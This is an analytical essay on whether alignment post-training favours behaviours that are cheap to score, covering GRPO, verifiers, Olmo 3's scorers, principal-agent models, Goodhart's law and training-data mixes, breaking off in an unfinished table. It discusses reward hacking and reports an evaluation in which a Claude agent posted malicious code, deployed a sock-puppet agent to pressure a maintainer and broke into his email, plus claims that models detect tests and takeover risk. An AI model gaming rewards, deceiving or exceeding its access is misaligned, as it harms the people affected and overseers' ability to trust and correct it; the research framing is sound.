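# How the availability of automatic metrics shapes which behaviours alignment training targets

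## How post-training scores behaviour, and what the claim says

A large language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text. This teaches it a great deal of knowledge but very little about how to behave. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", for example, it may continue with more quiz questions, because quiz questions tend to follow one another in its training text (Verma, 2026, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*). Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. Developers use it to make the model answer questions, follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and admit ignorance.

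Much of post-training needs a score for every answer, and some answers take far more effort to score than others. A program can check a sum almost instantly, but a doctor has to spend time assessing medical advice, and two doctors may disagree. One argument about AI development is that developers therefore train the behaviours that are easy to score, while the others stagnate or get worse.

Some behaviours, such as saying when there is too little information to answer a question, are easy to describe but awkward to score. For example, a woman writes that her 70-year-old father has felt tired for a month and that a blood test found his haemoglobin slightly low. She asks which illness he has. Iron deficiency, kidney disease, slow internal bleeding and several other conditions would all fit. The right reply is "I cannot tell from this", along with the tests that would narrow it down.

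### From imitation to scored attempts

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good replies and train the model to give a higher probability to each successive word of those replies. This method needs examples but no score. For the daughter's question, a person or a stronger model has to write a reply that declines to diagnose.

Preference tuning works on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use people's choices to train a second network, called a reward model, to score new answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second network and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Often, no person chooses the better answer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents an open family of models from the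 Allen Institute for AI. For the version that reasons at length before answering, the developers built the pairs mechanically, with a 32-billion-parameter model writing the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model writing the rejected one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a reward model for helpfulness trained on 66,000 pairs, all judged by an earlier DeepSeek model.

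In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and training strengthens the ones that score well compared with their siblings. Both Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-R1 use versions of an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each prompt the model samples a group of $G$ answers (eight for Olmo 3, sixteen for DeepSeek-R1), a scorer gives each answer a reward $r$, and the "advantage" of answer $i$ is its distance from the group average:

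$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. (DeepSeek-R1 also divides by the group's standard deviation, a step Ettinger and colleagues dropped because it gives extra weight to questions that are far too easy or hard.) In an example from Verma, four attempts at a maths question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, so by the formula above each right answer gets +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. If all four had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt, so training cannot act on differences between answers that the scores do not reflect.

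Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a verifier, a program that marks an answer right or wrong, as the scorer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contrasts it with RLHF through two prompts. A request for the sum of the primes below 20 has one correct result, 77, which a simple rule can extract from the reply and check. A request to explain opportunity cost has many good answers, and scoring them means weighing clarity, accuracy and completeness. Lambert worked on the paper that coined the term RLVR, and he recalls that the team first planned to call the method RL with ground truth rewards. "Verifiable" is broader because a test can accept many different correct programs even when there is no single true answer to compare them against.

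### The five scorers of Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues used five scorers in the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3, and they run from pure calculation to open-ended judgement.

For mathematics, a program tidies up the final answer, compares it with a reference answer using the algebra library SymPy, and returns 1 or 0. This takes a moment on an ordinary processor. The program recognises equivalent forms of an answer, but it does not check whether the reasoning was sound or whether a student could follow it. To score the daughter's question this way, someone would have to give it a single correct answer, say "iron deficiency". Suppose that two of eight sampled replies name that illness, five name others, and one says "I cannot tell from this". Subtracting the average score of 0.25 gives the two lucky guesses +0.75 and the other six replies, including the honest one, −0.25. In general, a guess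 that is right with probability $p$ scores $p$ on average and abstaining scores 0, so any guess with some chance of being right does better.

A developer could instead enter "cannot tell" as the correct answer, but someone with medical knowledge would then have to certify that the case is undecidable. Also, if all eight sampled replies name an illness, they all score zero, and Ettinger and colleagues remove such groups from training because they carry no signal.

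For code, the scorer runs the program against a set of test cases and returns either the share that pass or, in a stricter version, 1 only if all of them pass. This takes more resources, since a computer has to execute untried code. Ettinger and colleagues rented cloud functions for it, partly because testing a single program can take hundreds of megabytes or more. The scorer catches only the errors that the tests exercise, and there may be few tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares the original tests of MBPP, a collection of short programming exercises, with an extended version called MBPP+. The original has three tests per exercise, and MBPP+ has roughly a hundred. Neither version tests for readability or sensible design. This scorer can't be used on the daughter's question, because answering it doesn't produce a program to run.

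For instruction-following, small functions check up to five constraints stated in the prompt, such as a word limit, and the answer scores 1 only if it meets them all. These checks also take almost no compute, and they almost entirely ignore content. If the daughter had asked for a reply of under fifty words, a confident but wrong diagnosis of forty words would score 1.

For chat prompts that come with a reference answer, the judge is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model, prompted to write a short explanation and then a grade. The prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity and level of detail as criteria, and instructs the judge to accept valid variations on the reference. The judge can give full credit to "I cannot tell from this", provided that the reference answer also declines to diagnose, so the source of the references matters a lot. For one part of the chat data,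 Ettinger and colleagues had GPT-4.1 extract references from existing SFT examples. They then sampled eight trial answers per prompt from a smaller model and discarded prompts where the answers overlapped very little with the reference, treating those prompts as noisy or too difficult. That filter might well remove a prompt whose reference abstains while all eight trial answers diagnose.

The last scorer is the same judge without a reference. This saves the work of writing one, and the judge can grade responses to any prompt. But it is limited by what the judge model can work out itself. If the judge does not notice that a low haemoglobin reading fits half a dozen conditions, it may rate a fluent, detailed diagnosis as more helpful than a short admission of ignorance. Rubrics, which list criteria for a judge to grade one by one, are an attempt to make such judgements more precise.

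Scoring methods differ less in the compute they use than one might expect. Olmo 3's reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer, while the judge could write at most 2,048. For the 32-billion-parameter model, whose judge was about the same size, even the most compute-intensive scorer probably used a fraction of the compute needed to produce the answer.

The larger expense comes earlier, in building tasks and graders that hold up. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, were told of prices from $200 to $2,000 per task, and in rare cases $20,000. They compare this with the company Mechanize's estimate of about $2,400 in computing per task during training. Interviewees also said that graders needed many rounds of repair before they stopped rewarding tricks. *DeepSeek-R1* gives similar reasons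 for not using reward models on reasoning tasks at all: the model being trained learns to exploit them in long training runs, and retraining the reward models takes more computing. So "cheap to score" has to cover building the scorer and being able to train against it for a long time, as well as the cost of running it.

### Three links

The argument that alignment training neglects behaviours because they are hard to score contains three causal links. Each could hold without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

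**Task selection.** Ease of scoring affects which tasks and behaviours enter training at all. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, comes closest to stating this. His "law" is that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He lists five helpful properties: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. The daughter's question does badly on most of these. Wei adds that preparation, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests, can make a task easier to verify, so ease of scoring depends partly on whether someone has already done that work.

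Wei's law concerns how well training works, so a claim about task selection also requires that developers choose tasks on that basis. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rule-based scoring wherever possible because it is hard to manipulate. That is a preference among scorers for a given task, which is weaker than a preference among tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* provides a stronger example, in which a scorer's weakness did limit how much training one kind of behaviour received. Its second round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, but general instructions scored by preference-based reward models were included only in the last 400, because longer exposure to that score might lead the model to exploit it. A proper test would check whether, among tasks of similar value, those that are easier to score make up more of the training mix, or track which tasks are added after a new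 scorer becomes available.

**Proxy error** is the gap, within a single task, between the score and what developers want. Some of it does little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites a finding by Plesner and colleagues that RLVR tolerates up to 15% verifier noise if the noise averages out over training. Marking every abstention as wrong does not average out, because it pushes training in the same direction each time. Verma points out that a verifier can be the wrong one even though nobody can flatter it. In one of his runs, the training score held at 0.50 while true accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

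*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a milder case from training on Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. The score on held-out problems peaked at 0.581 at step 430, after which the model kept improving on its training problems but did worse on the held-out ones. The verifier used in training also produced the held-out score, so the paper warns that the curve may not measure progress on the original tasks. Testing for proxy error requires regrading the same answers to the same task by a stricter standard.

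Reward hacking is purely a form of proxy error. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a model learning a shortcut that the verifier accepts in place of the intended reasoning. A flawless verifier for mathematics would end reward hacking there, but training would still not include the daughter's question.

**Spillover.** Training on scored tasks also changes behaviour that nobody scored, for better or worse. A model trained on thousands of problems where a wrong guess scores the same as no answer may also guess when the daughter asks about her father's illness. Or it may carry over the habit of checking its own work and notice that she has left out most of what a diagnosis requires. Ettinger and colleagues saw harmful spillover when they trained only on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. Scores on IFEval rose, but scores on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval fell. Training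 on a mix of tasks that included judge-scored chat prevented the drop.

Neglect can look much like spillover. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained only by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, was weak at writing and at open-domain question answering, which covers questions on any subject. The training may have damaged those abilities or simply never developed them. To find out which, we would need to measure the unscored behaviour before and after training.

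### Other reasons for a lopsided mix

Even if training leans heavily towards mathematics and code, the cost of scoring is only one possible reason. Customers may want those skills, or developers may have set out to build models that reason, or they may expect practice on such tasks to improve everything else. The clearest way to distinguish these explanations is to ask how training would change if a cheap and reliable scorer for medical advice became available.

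| Explanation | What the task mix should follow | After a cheap scorer for medical advice appears |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring cost | Ease of checking, even for tasks that users rarely bring | Medical advice soon enters training in bulk |
| Customer demand | What users want or pay for, checkable or not | Little changes, since developers already train on it if customers want it |
| Priority on reasoning | Hard multi-step problems, including ones that are expensive to grade | Only the cases that call for long reasoning enter |
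| Expected transfer | Tasks that improve results elsewhere, with cheap tasks dropping out if they do not | It enters if trial runs show gains on other tasks |

Demand is hard to separate from the cost of measurement because demand can be counted in conversations or in revenue. Ettinger and colleagues cite research finding that people mostly use language models for advice and for recalling information, so counting conversations favours those uses. Counting revenue favours programming and office work, which Barber and Denain found to be the main directions of growth. One founder told them that the labs go by "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", which includes both demand and ease of measurement.

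*DeepSeek-R1* presents reasoning ability as the aim of the whole project. People also reason about contracts and diagnoses, but the rule-based rewards covered mathematics, code and logic. Ease of checking may have determined which kinds of reasoning the training targeted.

Expected transfer has the best direct support so far. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that mathematics might be shrinking as a share of training tasks, and a founder observed that such tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities. If scoring cost alone determined the mix, the easiest tasks to score should be the last to shrink. Ettinger and colleagues also chose their training mix partly by results. They trained on one dataset at a time, tracked a range of benchmarks over the first 500 to 1,000 steps, and gave slightly more weight to mathematics and instruction-following, which seemed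 the most effective. However, a program can mark most of the benchmarks in their evaluation suite. A dataset that taught a model to answer the daughter well would have been unlikely to raise those scores, so scoring cost may still have shaped the mix through the choice of benchmarks.

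## Theory: when paying for measurable work crowds out the rest

Schools faced a version of this problem before AI developers did. Around 1990, Americans were debating whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used a mathematical model to show when the opponents are right. In the model, a "principal" (here the school) hires an "agent" (the teacher) to do several tasks but can pay only for the results it can measure.

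### A teacher with two tasks

A small version of the model has two kinds of effort. The teacher puts $t_1$ into basic skills, which the tests measure, and $t_2$ into higher-order thinking, which they do not. The teacher picks the amounts that maximise

$$a\,t_1 + s(t_1+t_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}(t_1^2+t_2^2) - g\,t_1 t_2$$

Here $a$ is the pay for each unit of measured effort, and $s$ is the satisfaction that either kind of work brings without pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, an assumption missing from most earlier models. The squared terms are the burden of effort, which grows faster the more the teacher does.

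When $g$ is positive, work on one task makes the other more tiring, so the two compete for the teacher's energy. When $g$ is negative, work on one makes the other easier, as when pupils who read fluently may be easier to draw into a discussion.

The teacher keeps adding effort to each task until the last bit costs as much as it brings in. That gives two equations, $t_1 + g t_2 = a + s$ and $t_2 + g t_1 = s$, and solving them gives

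$$t_1 = \frac{a + s(1-g)}{1-g^2}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{s(1-g) - g\,a}{1-g^2}$$

Suppose $s=1$ and $g=0.5$. On a fixed wage ($a=0$), the teacher puts 0.67 units of effort into each task. Raising $a$ to 0.5 increases effort on the measured task to 1.33 and reduces effort on higher-order thinking to 0.33. Raising $a$ to 1 changes them to 2 and 0, so the teacher stops working on higher-order thinking, although that work is as enjoyable and valuable as before.

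Whether higher pay for measured work helps the school depends on how much it values each kind of work. If higher-order thinking is worth three times as much per unit as basic skills, total value falls from 2.67 to 2.33 to 2 as pay goes up. If they are worth the same, total value rises from 1.33 to 1.67 to 2. Each extra unit of measured effort displaces $g$ units of unmeasured effort, so the bonus lowers total value whenever unmeasured work is worth more than $1/g$ times (here, twice) as much per unit as measured work.

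With other values of $g$ the picture changes completely:

| $g$ | Efforts $(t_1, t_2)$ at $a=0$ | at $a=0.5$ | at $a=1$ | Total value if $t_2$ is worth three times $t_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (tasks compete) | (0.67, 0.67) | (1.33, 0.33) | (2, 0) | 2.67 → 2.33 → 2 |
| 0 (no interaction) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1) | (2, 1) | 4 → 4.5 → 5 |
| −0.5 (tasks help each other) | (2, 2) | (2.67, 2.33) | (3.33, 2.67) | 8 → 9.67 → 11.33 |

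In the bottom row, paying for test scores improves the teaching of higher-order thinking, which nobody measured or paid for. So in this model, paying for measurable work crowds out the rest only when $g$ is positive, and the sign of $g$ is an empirical question about teachers and classrooms.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out the best rate of pay, counting the teacher's own costs as well as the school's benefit. If the test has no random error, their formula reduces here to the value of the measured work minus $g$ times the value of the unmeasured work. With values of 1 and 3 and $g=0.5$, the rate is −0.5, a penalty for good test results. Since a teacher could lower the scores on purpose, the best practical rate is zero, which means a fixed wage. A better test wouldn't change this, because the problem comes from the work that isn't tested.

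Their most extreme example is a contractor who remodels a home, for whom only total effort matters ($g=1$ in the small version). The homeowner can check whether the job finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, draws all the contractor's effort away from what the homeowner cannot measure. On a fixed wage, the contractor does not mind how the time is divided and is willing to follow the homeowner's wishes. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer this as a reason why such contracts so rarely reward punctuality, although delays are common and disruptive.

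Another of their remedies is to split the job, so that one worker does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for a flat wage. They also point to some evidence that firms take measurement into account. In Anderson and Schmittlein's study of electronics companies, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents on commission was how hard it was to measure each person's sales.

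### Developers and models as agents

In one application to AI, the developer is the agent. Investors and customers compare companies by their benchmark scores, so $a$ is the money and attention that a higher score brings. Work on mathematics, code and other skills with automatic tests is $t_1$, and work on behaviours such as abstaining on the daughter's question is $t_2$. Staff time and computing spent on one are not available for the other, so $g$ is above zero. A company could then drift towards checkable tasks, a case of task selection, even if everyone who worked there cared about the rest.

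The model fits AI development only loosely. A school can set its teachers' pay, but nobody sets the reward for a benchmark point, so nobody can apply the fixed-wage remedy by deciding that scores will stop counting. A teacher has limited energy, whereas a company that does well on benchmarks can raise money and hire people for both kinds of work. Customers also eventually discover unmeasured behaviour by using the product, so some of the $t_2$ work is rewarded. And developers partly choose their own tests, as Ettinger and colleagues did when they put together the evaluation suite for Olmo 3.

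The other way is to treat the developer as the principal and the language model as the agent, with rewards in place of pay. But the crowding-out result depends on the terms that describe how the teacher feels about work, and these have no counterpart in a language model. The model has no cost of effort, so it does not need a bonus to make harder work worthwhile. Reinforcement learning adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, in whatever direction raises the score.

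The question of interference still applies: when training changes the weights to improve one behaviour, do other behaviours get better, get worse or stay the same? One could still call the answer $g$, but it would be a property of networks and datasets that only training experiments can measure. It may not be a fixed number for a given pair of tasks. In Ettinger and colleagues' runs, the harm that instruction-following training did to chat depended on the other data in the training mix.

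The scoring itself puts some pairs of behaviours in conflict. For example, a verifier that rewards lucky guesses discourages abstention. But rewarding correct algebra does not inherently discourage a kind tone.

Another difference is that the teacher in the example goes straight back to 0.67 and 0.67 if the school cancels the bonus, whereas a model keeps its weights when the rewards stop. A behaviour that training has weakened therefore does not recover.

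### Optimising a score that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that does not tire. The state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes that people value, and more of any attribute is always better. Because resources are limited, a state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designer gives the machine a proxy, a score that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one. The machine then changes the state step by step, keeping it feasible, until the proxy is as high as possible.

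If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled. This can happen even if lowering the omitted attribute is not part of the machine's objective and the proxy is perfectly accurate about everything it includes.

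Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each value at 5. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers have the system optimise only revenue and engagement. It raises those two to about 7.07 each and reduces the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. In the simulation, total value rose at first, then levelled off and fell, whichever two attributes were optimised.

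Their main theorem is stronger. It assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually makes it either infeasible or worse than any given standard (mathematicians call this compactness). Roughly, this holds if each further unit of an attribute adds less value for the resources it uses than the one before. Under this assumption, for any level of value, however terrible, optimising the proxy will end below that level if the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. This is true of every proxy that omits an attribute and of every method of optimisation.

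How worrying this is depends on how low each valued feature can fall. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, shows this with a small example. Happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ count equally and cannot fall below zero, and resources limit them to $2^x+2^y\le 20$. A machine that maximises happiness alone drives beauty to zero and ends at a total value of about 4.25. This is a loss if the world started at 3 of each, for a total of 6, but a small gain if it started at 2 of each, for a total of 4, because there was less beauty to lose. Neth also objects that the theorem's condition excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although optimising a proxy can obviously do harm in those cases too.

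Neth proposes a simpler condition, called Actual Balance. It holds when some feature omitted from the proxy is currently above its minimum, and every feasible world in which that feature falls to its minimum is worse than the present one. Under this condition, fully optimising the proxy must leave things worse than they were. Actual Balance is easier to apply to language models. Someone who thinks a model that never abstained would be worse than today's models, however good its mathematics, believes that the condition holds for abstention. Others might judge that better mathematics would be worth the loss.

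Two features of the theorem limit what it can show about alignment training. First, it assumes that attributes compete. Because $C$ rises with every attribute, a machine that has used up its resources can only raise one attribute by lowering another. Before that point, it may be able to raise them all. The theorem assumes the machine has reached this limit, but whether current language models have reached it is the question about $g$ again.

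The theorem also describes only the end of the process, not how quickly it is reached, and real training runs can stop before reaching it. DeepSeek deliberately kept its training on preference-based rewards short. Similarly, Neth's general recommendation is to stop when things seem to be getting worse overall and look for a better proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose more ambitious remedies. The machine could hold the omitted attributes constant, or people could keep revising the proxy so that it always covers the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. They prove that the process reaches the best feasible state when both remedies are combined. Neth replies that the designer would then have to measure every attribute at some point, and that people only use proxies because some attributes are too hard to measure. I think this is the central objection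 for language models. A developer who could easily measure how well a model handles the daughter's question would include that in the score.

### When the score itself goes wrong

So far we have assumed that the measured part of the work is measured correctly. Usually the measure is slightly wrong, and optimizing for it makes its errors matter more. This is commonly called Goodhart's law, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways it happens.

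In regressional Goodhart, the score is quality plus random noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for high noise. This happens with any imperfect measure. If quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point above average in quality.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches a region where the usual relationship between the metric and the goal no longer holds, as when the wind is too strong for a wind gauge to measure. A reward model can fail in the same way when long training produces answers unlike any in the reward model's own training data.

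In causal Goodhart, someone changes the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, a teacher can raise marks by teaching exam technique instead of the subject, or by altering the grades.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. The standard story, which may not be true, is that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a better-documented case, in which a South Carolina teacher gave pupils the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own rating.

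All four are kinds of proxy error. They explain how training on a checkable task can go wrong, but not why a developer would leave a task out.

### "You get what you measure"

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF, made a much larger argument under the heading "you get what you measure". A machine can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying thousands of messages and counting which ones work. Nobody can run the same process to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, since it may take decades to learn whether she helped to create the society he wants. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, breaks the argument into steps, which run roughly as follows:

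1. People already find it easier to pursue goals that they can measure.
2. Machine learning widens this gap, because it is especially good at pursuing such goals.
3. Companies and governments will therefore deploy AI systems that optimise measurable stand-ins for what they want, in policing, law-making and business.
4. These systems will gain more and more influence over decisions.
5. Eventually the stand-ins will come apart from the real aims, and by then people will be unable to take the influence back.

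The step about machine learning is close to Wei's law, and studies of training can test it. The other steps are about institutions, and the evidence for them is mostly historical. Clarke discusses CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and decide on promotions. In one year New York's reported crime was down 80%, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Pressure to look active also led police to target people who resembled known offenders. But Clarke thinks that "publish or perish", the pressure on academics to produce papers, may still do more good than harm. Measurable stand-ins do diverge from what people want, but the resulting damage varies a lot.

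The argument depends most on the claim that people will be unable to reverse course, and Clarke suggests five reasons for it. Anyone who gives up the systems while others keep them falls behind. Those who profit from the systems lobby to keep them. The official figures look good, so people disagree about whether anything is wrong. Society comes to depend on the systems and loses the skills to replace them. Finally, the systems may resist correction. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that he expects this lock-in mainly for the last two reasons.

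Critics of the argument point out that people usually notice when a new tool optimises the wrong thing. George Dantzig, who in the 1940s invented a method for solving optimisation problems, once used it to plan his own diet. The computer's first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more rounds he went back to using common sense. Computers have since spread everywhere, and people still care about love and justice even though no program can calculate them.

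Defenders reply that Dantzig's computer only gave advice, which he was free to ignore. Christiano's argument concerns systems that act on their own and run most of the economy, and there is no precedent for that. The closest case so far may be social media recommendation systems, which both sides can cite as evidence. Clarke cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who claims that systems built to maximise clicks made their users more extreme, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. But YouTube changed its system from maximising clicks to learning from people's feedback, so a company can correct a bad target even after it has become very profitable.

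Another objection is that what machine learning does well depends on more than ease of measurement. For example, it also needs plenty of data, and in 2019 it was weak at reasoning about causes. The usual answer is that greater capability would overcome most such limits but would only make a system with the wrong target hit it more reliably. I find this a fairly convincing reason to take measurement seriously, but it doesn't show that measurement matters more than customer demand or the other explanations for what developers train.

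Some critics also doubt that this is a separate danger. If AI systems pursue bad targets but accept correction, people can keep correcting them, as YouTube did. The loss becomes permanent only if the systems resist, and systems that resist correction to keep their influence are already a familiar worry, known as power-seeking. Christiano has largely accepted this argument. He regards the catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" as a kind of power-seeking, and the milder versions as a missed opportunity to use AI well on problems without quick feedback, such as improving government.

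### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano returned to the subject at the 2026 Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. He opened by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within the next three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

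Training rewards a system for getting a high score rather than for helping people, and systems are learning to game the grading. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes Christiano's main example, which comes from a safety evaluation of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. When a human maintainer stood in the way, it created a second agent that posed as a user and argued for the change, and it also broke into the maintainer's email.

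This is what one would expect from a system that optimises a goal that omits honesty. But it is one case, and it comes from an evaluation, so it cannot show which part of training was responsible. Christiano also said that AI systems can tell when they are being tested and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, even a good test of a neglected behaviour may become less informative once the systems can recognise it.

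In an interview a few days later (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next year at nearer 10% than 1%. By Patel's summary, he thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. His forecast also rests on assumptions unrelated to scoring. He gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and he doubts that AI companies could keep thieves from copying it if they tried to delay its release. The claim that training favours whatever is easy to score does not depend on the forecast or these assumptions.

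## Composition studies: which tasks post-training data and benchmarks contain

The economic models do not show what developers actually do. Counting the tasks in their training data and benchmarks is one way to find out. If developers choose tasks because they are easy to score, tasks that a program can score should make up a larger share than their usefulness justifies. The leading AI companies do not publish their training data mixes, so the counts below come from developers who do, whose models have roughly 7 to 120 billion parameters.

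### What goes into reinforcement learning

Ettinger and colleagues list every dataset they used for Olmo 3. Reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version, used 104,869 prompts: 30,186 with constraints such as word limits, 30,186 in mathematics, 23,110 in code and 21,387 in general chat. Programs mark the responses to about 80% of the prompts, all except those in general chat.

A third of the chat prompts are college-level exam questions with answers by subject experts. Another third come from the training data of an earlier model, Tülu 3, and the rest come from WildChat, a log of people's conversations with chatbots. Only 7% of the mix comes directly from a record of what people ask, and the developers filtered that part to English prompts that needed no mathematics or code. They also found so much role-play that they limited each fictional character to ten appearances. In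 an intermediate version of the chat data, with 57,819 prompts, a character called Natsuki appeared 1,284 times.

The totals reflect the developers' decisions more than how much data was available. Mathematics and instruction constraints have exactly the same number of prompts, which fits the developers' statement that they used roughly equal amounts from each domain. Their choice of these four domains, rather than others such as medical advice or honesty about uncertainty, still needs explaining.

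Two other developers give comparable figures. *Mellum 2* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model from JetBrains, which makes programming tools, and *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) describes a model from the business software company ServiceNow. The table gives each kind of task as a share of prompts. Olmo 3 Instruct is the version of Olmo that answers directly, without a long chain of reasoning.

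| | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct | Mellum 2 Instruct | Apriel-Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 104,869 | 171,950 | 260,500 | about 94,000 |
| Mathematics | 29% | 37% | 23% | 19% |
| Code | 22% | 12% | 22% | 32% |
| Instruction constraints | 29% | 22% | 19% | 15% |
| Tool use | none | none | 14% | 34% |
| Logic puzzles and similar | none | none | 13% | none |
| Exam questions | 7% | 7% | 9% | none |
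| Other chat | 14% | 22% | none | none |
| Safety or honesty | none | none | none | none |

Customer demand explains some of the differences. ServiceNow's customers want software that can operate other software, and tool use is the largest category in its mix. JetBrains sells to programmers. Olmo 3 Instruct is for everyday chat and has a larger share of chat prompts than Olmo 3 Think, although it also has a larger share of mathematics.

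The last row is harder to explain by demand, since all these companies' customers would presumably like a model that admits when it does not know. None of the four mixes is designed to train that behaviour, although training could still reward it, because a category label does not determine what gets rewarded. For example, the judge that scores Olmo's chat prompts could give a high mark to an honest "I cannot tell from this".

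Kojic and colleagues used RLVR instead of RLHF because every prompt "admits an unambiguous, programmatic correctness check", so they did not need a reward model, whose noise might swamp the training signal. This explains why they chose a verifier for these prompts, whereas the scoring-cost explanation concerns why the prompts were chosen. They do not say whether they picked the prompts because a verifier existed.

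A developer with more resources can include more kinds of tasks. Nvidia trained its Nemotron 3 Super model on 37 datasets in 21 environments (sets of tasks, each with its own scorer). Besides mathematics, code, science and tool use, they cover chat and safety. One safety environment trains the model to stop refusing harmless requests, and another trains it to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its rules. Nvidia also ran a reward model alongside the verifiers and added a separate round of RLHF at the end. Both safety environments concern refusals, though, and a judge can recognise a refusal more easily than it can distinguish a well-founded "I cannot tell" from a lazy one.

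### Prompt counts and training weight

A count of prompts is only a rough guide to how much a model learns from each kind of task. The clearest demonstration comes from Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon. Their supervised fine-tuning used 9 million examples, and they report both the number of examples in each category and the number of tokens from which the model learned:

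| Category | Share of examples | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| General agent tasks | 39.6% | 14.2% |
| General chat | 17.7% | 12.2% |
| Science and engineering | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| Mathematics | 12.7% | 29.4% |
| Code | 8.8% | 15.7% |
| Coding agent tasks | 6.1% | 19.7% |

Mathematics and coding-agent data make up less than a fifth of the examples but nearly half the tokens, because worked solutions and coding sessions are long. Together with the code category, they account for 28% of the examples and 65% of the tokens, so counting examples understates how much of the training goes to mathematics and programming.

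The number of attempts per prompt also matters in reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each reasoning prompt and 64 to each coding prompt, so each coding prompt produced four times as many scored attempts.

General chat makes up 20% of Olmo 3's prompts, but it may carry more or less weight in training than that share suggests, and the published figures are not enough to tell which. Every token in a batch counts equally, which favours tasks with long answers. But training also skips any prompt whose eight sampled answers all receive the same score. If the model solves a mathematics problem one time in ten, all eight attempts will fail about 43% of the time ($0.9^8 \approx 0.43$), and the prompt then contributes nothing. Chat prompts will seldom be skipped this way if a judge can give their answers any mark between 0 and 1.

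### One model at three stages

Olmo 3 Think also allows a comparison within a single project, because the same developers, with the same users in mind, assembled data for three training stages with very different scoring needs. The shares below are for the 7-billion-parameter model and count examples or prompts by dataset.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
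|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,268,468 | 200,000 | 104,869 |
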